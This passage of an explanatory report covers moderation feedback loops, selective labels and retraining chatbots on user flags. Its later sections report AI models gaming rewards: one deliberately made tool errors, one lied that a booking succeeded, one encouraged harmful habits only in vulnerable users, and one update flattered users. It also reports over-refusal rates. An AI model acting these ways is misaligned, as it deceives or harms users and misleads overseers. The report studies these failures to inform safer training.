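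This suggests that a filter may need surprisingly few dialect examples, as long as their labels are right. Kim and colleagues knew which prompts were harmful because they started from existing sets of harmful and harmless prompts. A company that balances flagged posts can't be sure its labels are right. If A's viewers have caused B's ordinary jokes to be labeled "harmful", training the filter on more of those jokes will reinforce the mistake.

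*Jury Learning* (2022) describes a way to choose whose judgement counts. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a post. A developer picks a jury, say six people from A and six from B, and the model combines their predicted ratings into a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

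Someone still has to decide how many jury seats B gets, but that decision is visible. In an ordinary training set, B's influence depends on who happened to do the labelling. Jury learning also requires enough ratings from B to predict what its members think, and the disagreement over reclaimed slurs suggests that a few annotators would not be enough.

### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Bridging algorithms infer people's viewpoints from their past votes and look for agreement between those who usually disagree, so they don't require information about anyone's identity. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write notes adding context to posts and other volunteers rate the notes. Meta has modelled its own notes programme on it.

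The system started in 2021 as Birdwatch and used majority rule until it switched to bridging in March 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied the switch in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* and concluded that it made rating less polarised. The platform had told raters about the change, so some may have deliberately adjusted how they voted.

The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

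predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall average tendency to rate notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's own generosity.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm sets all these values together so that its predictions fit the votes as closely as possible. Only *i*ₙ determines whether the public sees the note. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that a note needed an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

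Suppose a helpful vote is 1, an unhelpful vote is 0, and μ and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.5 for everyone. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. If the ninety find a note helpful and the ten don't, an *f*ₙ of 0.5 and an *i*ₙ of 0 predict every vote correctly, and the note stays hidden despite 90% support. If all 100 find it helpful, an *f*ₙ of 0 and an *i*ₙ of 0.5 predict every vote correctly, and the note appears.

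If only the ninety have voted, either explanation would fit their votes. *Birdwatch* penalises large values of *i*ₙ much more heavily than large values of *f*ₙ, so the algorithm mostly attributes one-sided support to viewpoint.

A company could use the same equation for flags, with "harmful" in place of "helpful". The majority alone could then no longer get B's ordinary posts labelled harmful. But the equation needs votes from people who think a post is fine as well as from people who object to it, and people who don't flag a post haven't voted that it is fine. So the company would have to show a sample of flagged posts to people with different viewpoints and ask each person whether the posts are harmful.

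The viewpoints also have to reflect disagreement about the kind of speech being flagged. If past votes mainly separate left from right, speakers of a dialect may be spread across both sides, and both sides could agree that the dialect sounds abusive.

### Harm that only a minority recognises

The most serious objection to bridging is that it can ignore harm that only one group understands. Suppose someone posts a coded insult against group B. Viewers in B recognise it and flag it 2% of the time, while viewers in group A see nothing wrong and flag it 0.05% of the time. The table compares this post with ordinary posts and with an open threat that both groups flag 2% of the time. The last column shows scores under a simple form of bridging, in which a post scores high only if both groups flag it often.

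| Post | Flags per 1,000 views | Average of the groups' flag rates | Lower of the groups' flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ordinary post | 0.85 | 0.225% | 0.05% |
| B's ordinary post | 3.65 | 0.225% | 0.05% |
| Coded insult against B | 2.45 | 1.025% | 0.05% |
| Open threat | 20 | 2% | 2% |

A threshold of three flags removes B's ordinary posts and leaves up the insult against B. Bridging protects the ordinary posts but treats the insult the same way. Only averaging the two groups' flag rates separates the ordinary posts from the insult. Automated filters are also known to miss coded insults. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services they tested missed much of the hate speech that avoids slurs and other explicit language.

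Recent studies of Community Notes suggest that requiring agreement suppresses useful judgements, although none tests harms that only a minority recognises. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of helpful notes in a simulation where everyone rated every note. In larger simulations with sparse ratings, it withheld more than 40% under every condition tested. Real ratings are also sparse, since nobody reads every note.

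*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes that appeared and later vanished had more polarised ratings than notes that stayed up. When the researchers removed the votes of raters with dissimilar views, the vanished notes gained the most in estimated helpfulness. The paper leaves open whether opposition from the other side removed bad notes or was partisan. A small number of people can also have a large effect. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that very active raters influence whether notes keep their status.

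*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, points out that voting takes time and that bridging does not correct bias by omission. If nobody writes a note about a false claim in a small language, the algorithm has nothing to evaluate. Even if someone does write one, it must get high predicted ratings from both camps, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, and a small language community may not have enough raters in each.

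A company can avoid the worst of this by using bridging only to decide which flags become "harmful" labels without further review. A lack of agreement should not produce a "harmless" label, because that would train the filter to allow the coded insult. Posts that one group flags far more than the other should go to reviewers who know that group's language. In the example, B's viewers flag the insult 40 times as often as A's, so it would be easy to find. The rule would also send reviewers B's ordinary posts, which A's viewers flag eight times as often as B's, and reviewers who know the slang could label those harmless.

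## Retraining the filter when blocked outputs cannot be flagged

Users can't flag outputs that the filter blocked, so even if a company counts flags fairly, each version of the filter affects which examples train the next one. The filter's scores can also influence the people who label those examples, if they see the scores while they work.

### Labels that exist only for what got through

Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision allowed someone to observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart attacks and related conditions, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had described a closely related problem in 1983. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients they already suspect are ill, they never find out how many of the others were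 ill.

In the earlier invented example, the service's filter blocks 900 of each day's 1,000 harmful answers, along with 9,990 harmless ones. Engineers who retrain the filter must decide how to handle these 10,890 blocked answers.

| Treatment of blocked answers | Wrong labels | Likely effect on the next filter |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all harmful | 9,990 (92%) | It repeats the old filter's false positives |
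| Label them all harmless | 900 (8%) | It learns to allow 90% of the day's harmful answers |
| Leave them out | None | It has to guess about answers unlike any it was trained on |

If engineers treat every unflagged answer as harmless, they will accidentally label blocked answers harmless too, because users had no chance to flag them.

Leaving the blocked answers out avoids false labels, but the training set then contains no answers that scored above the threshold. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, when some kinds of cases never receive labels, a model can only extrapolate to them, and it may do so wrongly. The company also cannot discover that 92% of its blocks are mistakes.

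Lenders have a similar problem, because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. This is risky for a filter, because the model would have no labels for answers like the blocked ones. If that model is the old filter, the new one will mostly learn to reproduce its predictions.

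*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that selective labels are hardest to correct when people made the original decisions using information that nobody recorded. Filters are easier in this respect because engineers can look up the score that led to each block. But a fixed threshold blocks every answer that scores above it, so users never flag those answers, and statistical adjustment can't make up for having no data on them.

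### When users can contest a block

Users can sometimes object to a block even though they can't see what the filter blocked. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Fable 5 model and may visibly switch a blocked request to a less capable model. According to a company notice quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, users who think the switch was a mistake can press thumbs-down or file an appeal, and these reports help tune the filters.

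Complaints like these can help reviewers find false positives, but they don't show how common false positives are. Someone seeking help with a weapon may complain as readily as a biology student, and a student who is satisfied with the weaker model's answer may not complain at all.

Fable 5's first biology filter was an extreme case of selective labels. Anthropic deliberately launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, so users had very few biology answers to flag. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and professional dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update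 cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

A company can use written rules to create examples of harmless questions without waiting for flags. But those examples depend on what the writers expect people to ask, so checking a random sample of real blocked requests would still be useful. The 85% figure measures the drop in blocks, and the announcement doesn't say how often the new filter misses harmful requests.

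An earlier update had made a different filter stricter. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a filter that stopped their technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin".

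A company that uses such a margin should ask reviewers only whether the content is harmful, not whether the filter was right to block it. If asked about the block, reviewers may approve it even for a harmless request that falls within the margin. If engineers then store that verdict as "harmful", the next filter will treat requests in the margin as harmful, and the company may add another margin around them. Engineers can create the margin by lowering the filter's threshold for blocking.

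### Reviewers who see the model's verdict

Reviewers' labels are not independent of the model if they see its answer before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers match excerpts from community conversations to a list of themes. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccines, and the majority decided the label.

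Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, also rose from 0.47 to 0.79. It rose because the human labels used to grade GPT-4 had moved closer to GPT-4's own labels, which had not changed.

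Workers with suggestions took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with about 54 seconds for those without, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers.

Reviewers may defer less when they check a paracetamol dose against an official guide, because a dose is less open to interpretation than the themes in a conversation. A study of hateful content, *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), is also more reassuring. It found that annotators agreed with one another about equally well with a model's hints (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) and without them (0.57), and concluded that the hints had a negligible effect. But this is weak evidence, because the hints could change which labels annotators chose without changing how much they agreed.

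In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its wrong suggestions uncorrected. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Hiding the filter's score from reviewers is simpler than trying to train or pay them to ignore it.

### Highlighted edits on Wikipedia

A score can also affect labels by changing what people look at. On Wikipedia, a machine-learning system called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. A tool called RCFilters highlights edits whose scores pass certain thresholds, and volunteers decide whether to revert (undo) them.

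*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied the tool on 23 language editions by comparing edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. An edit just above the threshold should be almost the same quality as one just below it, but only the first is highlighted. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore probably due to the highlight. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The table gives approximate estimates for the English edition.

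| Highlight | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.6% | 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | 25% | 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 73% | 80% |

The last row is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that level.

If Wikipedia trained ORES on reverts, an edit scoring just above the lowest threshold would be three times as likely to count as damaging as a near-identical edit just below it. ORES avoids some of this problem because volunteers label edits for training on a separate screen that hides clues about who made them. But its developers also included edits by established editors and assumed they were harmless, which could hide damage by trusted people.

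Highlighting had a mixed effect on fairness. At the "likely damaging" threshold, it raised the revert rate from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered editors and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered ones. The gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6, even though ORES is biased against people who edit without an account. It shrank mostly because volunteers had been overlooking similar edits by registered users.

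A different comparison gave the opposite result. Among registered editors at the "maybe damaging" threshold, highlighting raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for people without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for people with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been especially suspicious of people without profile pages before highlighting. The highlights would then have had no prejudice to reduce, so nothing would have offset ORES's own bias.

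The researchers also measured the share of reverts that a third person later undid, as a sign that the original revert was unfair. For edits by unregistered editors, this share fell slightly at the two higher thresholds, from 3.1% to 2.8% and from 3.3% to 2.9%. This suggests that the extra reverts were not careless. But the third person may also have seen the highlight, which could have made them less willing to restore the edit.

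For a company retraining a filter, these results support using scores to choose what people review, since scores can draw attention to harm that reviewers would otherwise miss. They don't support showing reviewers the scores while they label.

### How a small difference can run away

Using scores to choose what people review has its own danger if the findings then determine where people look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this with a simple model of a city with two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day:

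1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area with that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of black balls represents the system's estimate of B's share of the crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, this estimate settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and chance. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, the estimate is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

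If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the system eventually sends every patrol to B. Let *x* be the current share of black balls. The probability that the next ball added is black is:

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

As long as both colours remain, this probability is greater than *x*. When *x* is 50%, the probability is 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. But when *x* reaches 52.4%, the probability is 54.8%, so the share of black balls tends to keep rising. Eventually hardly anyone is in A to record crime, even though A still has nearly as much of it as B.

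Reports from residents reduce the problem because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 30%, B gets 82% of patrols instead of 75%.

The correction discards more findings from the area that gets more patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the system keeps each finding from A with 10% probability and each from B with 90% probability, it keeps about nine from each area.

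It could also keep every finding and divide each count by the probability of a patrol, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. This is inverse probability weighting, which survey statisticians use when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The uncorrected urn sent every patrol to an area that should have received 57% of them. The correction appeared to make that share settle at the right level. The researchers assumed that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in each area, and warn that the correction might fail otherwise.

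The model fits a company whose reviewers inspect the topics where the filter's scores are highest and look harder at a topic each time they find harm there. It doesn't fit users' flags well, because more patrols in an area produce more recorded crime, whereas more blocking on a topic leaves users with fewer outputs to flag and makes the topic look safer. Since users can't flag blocked outputs, their flags also can't correct the estimate the way residents' reports do.

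The urn also isn't updated when a patrol finds nothing, while a company can record its reviewers' "harmless" verdicts. If the company kept reviewing both topics, it could correctly estimate the rates of 10% and 11% by dividing the number of harmful outputs by the number reviewed for each topic. A filter also learns from similarities between topics, whereas the urn treats the two areas as separate. We therefore shouldn't expect a filter to concentrate on one topic as completely as the urn does. But the correction still works for filters if every output has some chance of review.

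### Reviewing a random sample of blocked outputs

Users can't flag outputs they never see, so a company can send a random sample of blocked outputs to trained reviewers. It could get similar information by showing some blocked outputs to users. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which the company hid posts with high toxicity scores from some members while a control group saw everything. Showing users blocked content may be acceptable when it is only rude posts, but a chatbot's filter may be blocking a lethal dose or instructions for a weapon, and users should never be the ones to test whether such a block was correct.

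Reviewers should not see the score or know that the filter blocked the output. If their queue held only blocked outputs, they could guess that each one had been blocked, so the company should mix in outputs that the filter allowed. Some filters block a request before the generator has answered. Reviewers then have to judge only the request, unless the company can safely generate the answer for them in a closed system.

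If the company reviews 2% of blocked outputs, each reviewed case represents 50 blocked outputs, so it gets a weight of 50 in estimates and training. For the invented service, that means about 218 reviews a day. If the reviewers find 18 harmful answers and 200 harmless ones, the company can estimate that the filter blocked 900 harmful answers and 10,000 harmless ones.

The table shows how much reviewing time different sample sizes require. One minute per review is close to the time Schroeder and colleagues' unaided workers took for a short excerpt, while five minutes leaves time to look up medical guidance. The last column shows roughly where 95% of daily estimates would fall if the true number of harmful blocked answers were 900.

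| Share reviewed | Weight per case | Reviews per day | Hours at 1 minute each | Hours at 5 minutes each | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 54 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 70–1,730 |
| 2% | 50 | 218 | 3.6 | 18 | 490–1,310 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 871 | 14.5 | 73 | 700–1,100 |
| 100% | 1 | 10,890 | 182 | 908 | 900 |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many reviews. Pooling a week of 2% samples would reduce the error on the daily average from about 46% to 17% without extra daily reviews.

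Weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes, since one wrong label with a weight of 50 has the same effect in training as 50 wrong labels. Suppose reviewers judge 95% of both harmful and harmless answers correctly. They would label about 12.4% of the blocked answers harmful, when the true figure is 8.3%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a standard correction:

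true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of harmful cases reviewers recognise, and *f* is the share of harmless cases they wrongly call harmful. In the example, (12.4% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) gives about 8.3% again. This corrects the estimate but does not identify which labels are wrong, so a second reviewer is still worthwhile for cases with large weights.

### Sampling what the filter allowed

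The company also needs a random sample of the outputs that users saw. Flags can't replace this sample, because weighting them correctly would require knowing the probability that a particular user would flag a particular output, and nobody knows that. But sampling every output at the same rate would be very inefficient. The filter allows 989,110 outputs each day, and only 100 of them are harmful. Reviewing a random 2% of a day's allowed outputs would take about 330 hours at one minute each and find about two harmful ones.

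Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest reduce this cost by using risk scores to choose which posts to check. Their system samples posts every day, favoring those with high scores or many views. It adds a small constant to the scores so that every viewed post has some chance of selection. It weights each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability and never uses the score as a label. A language model, checked against human experts, labels the sample for less than a tenth of the cost of human review alone. The sample covers only posts that people saw, so a company copying the method would still need a separate sample of blocked outputs.

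Very unequal weights make estimates less precise. Suppose a sample has 200 cases with a weight of 50 and 20 with a weight of 1,000. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective sample size, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the 220 reviews are only about as informative as 44 with equal weights. One harmful answer among the 20 would also add 1,000 to the estimated total. Engineers can cap the largest weights to make estimates steadier, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

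### Old examples and old verdicts

Even with a good sample, training only on recent data is risky. If a filter has blocked a certain scam for six months, users will have flagged few or no recent examples of it. A new filter trained only on recent flags might let the scam through again. Keeping old examples that reviewers have checked helps prevent this.

In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing old and new examples for another Pinterest system, which looks for low-quality posts. The system lets low-scoring posts through and sends the rest to human reviewers, who also check a sample of the posts it let through. Reviewers therefore see most of the posts it stops but few of those it allows, so its blind spot is the opposite of a chatbot filter's.

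In a simulation using six months of real data, the researchers retrained the model each month and tested it on the following month's data. They measured the share of low-quality posts it would miss if it let through the lower-scoring half of all posts. Without retraining, the model missed 21.7% on average. Retraining on a representative random sample of stored examples reduced this to 17.7%. Retraining on a mixture of representative, recent and borderline examples, with limits on how far it could differ from normal traffic, reduced it to 13.3%.

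In a test on the final month, a model retrained on its past errors missed 72% of low-quality posts, while one retrained on a random selection missed 16%. Gao and colleagues think the first model learned too much from a distorted set of labels. Companies that train on flags could have the same problem, because even perfectly accurate flags on harmful outputs consist entirely of the filter's misses. The size of the effect may be different for harm filters, but flagged examples should make up only part of the training set.

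Pinterest also stores the model version, the score, the source of each label and the probability that a reviewer would check the case. A company needs the same records to limit how many labels come from earlier versions of its filter. Suppose version 1 wrongly blocks answers about a rare drug, and engineers save those blocks as "harmful" labels. Version 2 learns the mistake and produces more of the same labels, so version 3 trains on even more wrong labels. If engineers know where each label came from, they can keep a human reviewer's verdict on the drug answers and discard the automatic ones. If they want to keep some automatic labels, they can train one filter with them and one without, then compare the two on the anchor set.

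## Retraining the generator on flags

A filter can only block or allow the paracetamol answer, but a retrained generator can replace it with a correct one. The generator can also learn to avoid flags without becoming safer, for example by refusing to discuss doses.

### How a flag changes the generator

A generator assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the most direct way to use a flag is to make the flagged answer less probable. *KTO* (2024) introduced a popular method that needs only a good-or-bad verdict on each answer, so it suits flags and thumbs ratings. It starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

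*r* = log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the answer's probability under the generator being trained, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is its probability under a reference model, usually a copy of the generator from before this round of training. *r* starts at 0 and becomes negative as the answer becomes less likely.

Training then adjusts the generator to make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible:

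loss for an approved answer = λ₁ × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))]

loss for a flagged answer = λ₂ × [1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))]

- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5.
- *z* estimates how far the generator as a whole has moved from the reference model.
- β controls how quickly the loss levels off as *r* moves away from *z*.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of approved and flagged answers. Engineers can raise λ₂ if they have few flags.

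Suppose β is 0.1, *z* is 0 and both weights are 1. The loss on the flagged paracetamol answer starts at 0.5. If training makes that answer a thousand times less likely, *r* is −6.9 and the loss falls to 0.33.

Training on a flagged answer lowers its probability, but the loss does not depend on which answers become more likely instead. These could include the right dose, a refusal or a different wrong dose. If the company has approved answers to similar questions, they can steer training towards the right dose.

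Engineers can also train a reward model to predict how likely users are to flag an answer. The generator produces several new answers to each prompt, and training favours those with the lowest predicted chance of a flag. This lets a few flags influence answers to many other questions. But it also favours harmful answers that the reward model wrongly rates as unlikely to be flagged.

### Fewer flags without less harm

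With either method, training rewards the generator for not being flagged. The generator can avoid flags by causing less harm or by making users less likely to flag the harm it causes.

Suppose users ask a chatbot 50,000 questions about medicines. It gives harmful answers to 1,000 of them and to no other questions. Users flag 5% of the harmful answers and never flag a refusal as harmful. The table shows three changes that would each cut correct flags by 90%.

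| What the generator learns | Harmful answers | Correct flags | Harmless answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| To answer correctly in nine out of ten of the harmful cases | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| To refuse nine out of ten questions about medicines | 100 | 5 | 44,100 |
| To give harmful answers that users flag a tenth as often | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at correct flags could not tell the last three rows apart. Refusing may also be easier to learn than answering correctly, because a flag on a wrong dose doesn't include the right dose.

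The wording of the button affects which change is most likely. People have little reason to report a refusal as "harmful", so harm flags push the generator towards refusing. But people may well give a refusal a general thumbs-down, so ratings can push the generator towards refusing less.

### Refusing too much

For safety, developers often train generators on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can make a generator refuse harmless requests too. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases, such as "create a video" and "can you help me", and the generator can learn to associate those phrases with refusal.

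The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model that initially refused almost no requests. They trained one version on harmful requests with refusals, plus about 22,000 general requests with helpful answers. For another version, they replaced the general requests with 248 harmless ones, which they made by removing the harmful part of the harmful requests. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. The table shows how often each version refused harmless prompts.

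| Harmless prompts | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Everyday requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Requests that only look harmful | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |

The model was somewhat less safe after training with the matched examples, complying with 2–8% of harmful requests, depending on the test, compared with at most 1.4% after training with the general examples. Before training, it had complied with at least 80%.

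These refusal rates are unusually high, and other training recipes may do much less damage. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small model's probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of safety training. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is imprecise. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a similar method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with a judged rate of 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. But an error of that size could not explain a rise from 0% to 96%.

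Flags may make this problem worse, because a harmful answer can follow a reasonable question. Xue and colleagues' requests were themselves harmful. If engineers paired the nurse's question about paracetamol with a refusal, they would train the generator to refuse a question it should answer.

Current models still refuse many harmless requests on sensitive topics. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that frontier models refused legitimate biology research prompts in 20% of trials, and three models refused them more than half the time. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these prompts but 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusals did not simply increase with risk. *Door-in-the-Face* reports that recent models refuse at most 2.8% of harmless prompts on an older test but 15–45% on a newer, harder one. These studies don't show how much user flags contributed to these refusals.

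Before retraining the generator, a company should also check whether it caused the refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face*, a separate filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of one set of harmless prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the refusals came from the filter.

The coding tool Cursor had a similar problem with a model trained on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that can release a new version of the model every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits to users' code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

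The engineers had also been discarding examples in which the model misused a software tool. The model learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. A chatbot company could create the same incentive if its training data for the generator left out every answer the filter blocked, because the generator would then receive no penalty for those answers.

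In a live comparison, Cursor's method did reduce dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%, and the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to succeed when real users are trying to get things done. This argument is more convincing for code, which users can run, than for medical advice that they can't check.

### The GPT-4o update

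GPT-4o is the best-known example of a chatbot getting worse after its developer gave users' ratings more influence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained with an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

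Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' doubts.

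OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, which answers users prefer, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups could score well on these by flattering people.

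Along with the ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how much each change contributed.

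These were ratings of whether users liked an answer, not flags for harm. Training only on harm flags would not directly reward flattery, but it would do little to discourage it, because someone who enjoys having their anger validated has no reason to flag the answer. If another part of the reward favours pleasing answers, harm flags are unlikely to offset it.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

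Meta published a more controlled test of the same kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety.

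They tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
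| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The first gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Even the larger gain meant only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers.

The "bye" column shows an unwanted side effect of training on hearts. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason, in one case turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In a medical conversation, such a model might not ask about a patient's age or other medicines.

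Safety scores also fell in both versions. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. That reward made the drop in safety scores smaller but did not prevent it.

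Meta later used user reactions more cautiously in its character chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these models. Trained annotators compared answers, marked unnecessary refusals and rewrote poor responses, and their preferences provided the main reward. The researchers tried several models of user behaviour but kept only two, which predicted thumbs-ups and whether the user would continue the conversation. They used these to select training examples and said it was an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

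Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Meta chose engagement as its standard of success, but people can also spend more time with a chatbot that is bad for them.

### Models that learned to manipulate a few users

A generator can also learn to behave harmfully only with the people least likely to object. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly retrained a small Llama 3 model with KTO on the conversations these users rated best and worst.

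In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The lie got a good rating because the user would only discover the harm later.

In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Only 2% of them rated it well for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background information and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a real service behaved this way, a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with vulnerable users, and those users would be unlikely to flag the advice.

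The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding ordinary safety examples.** These made up as much as 75% of the training data but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.
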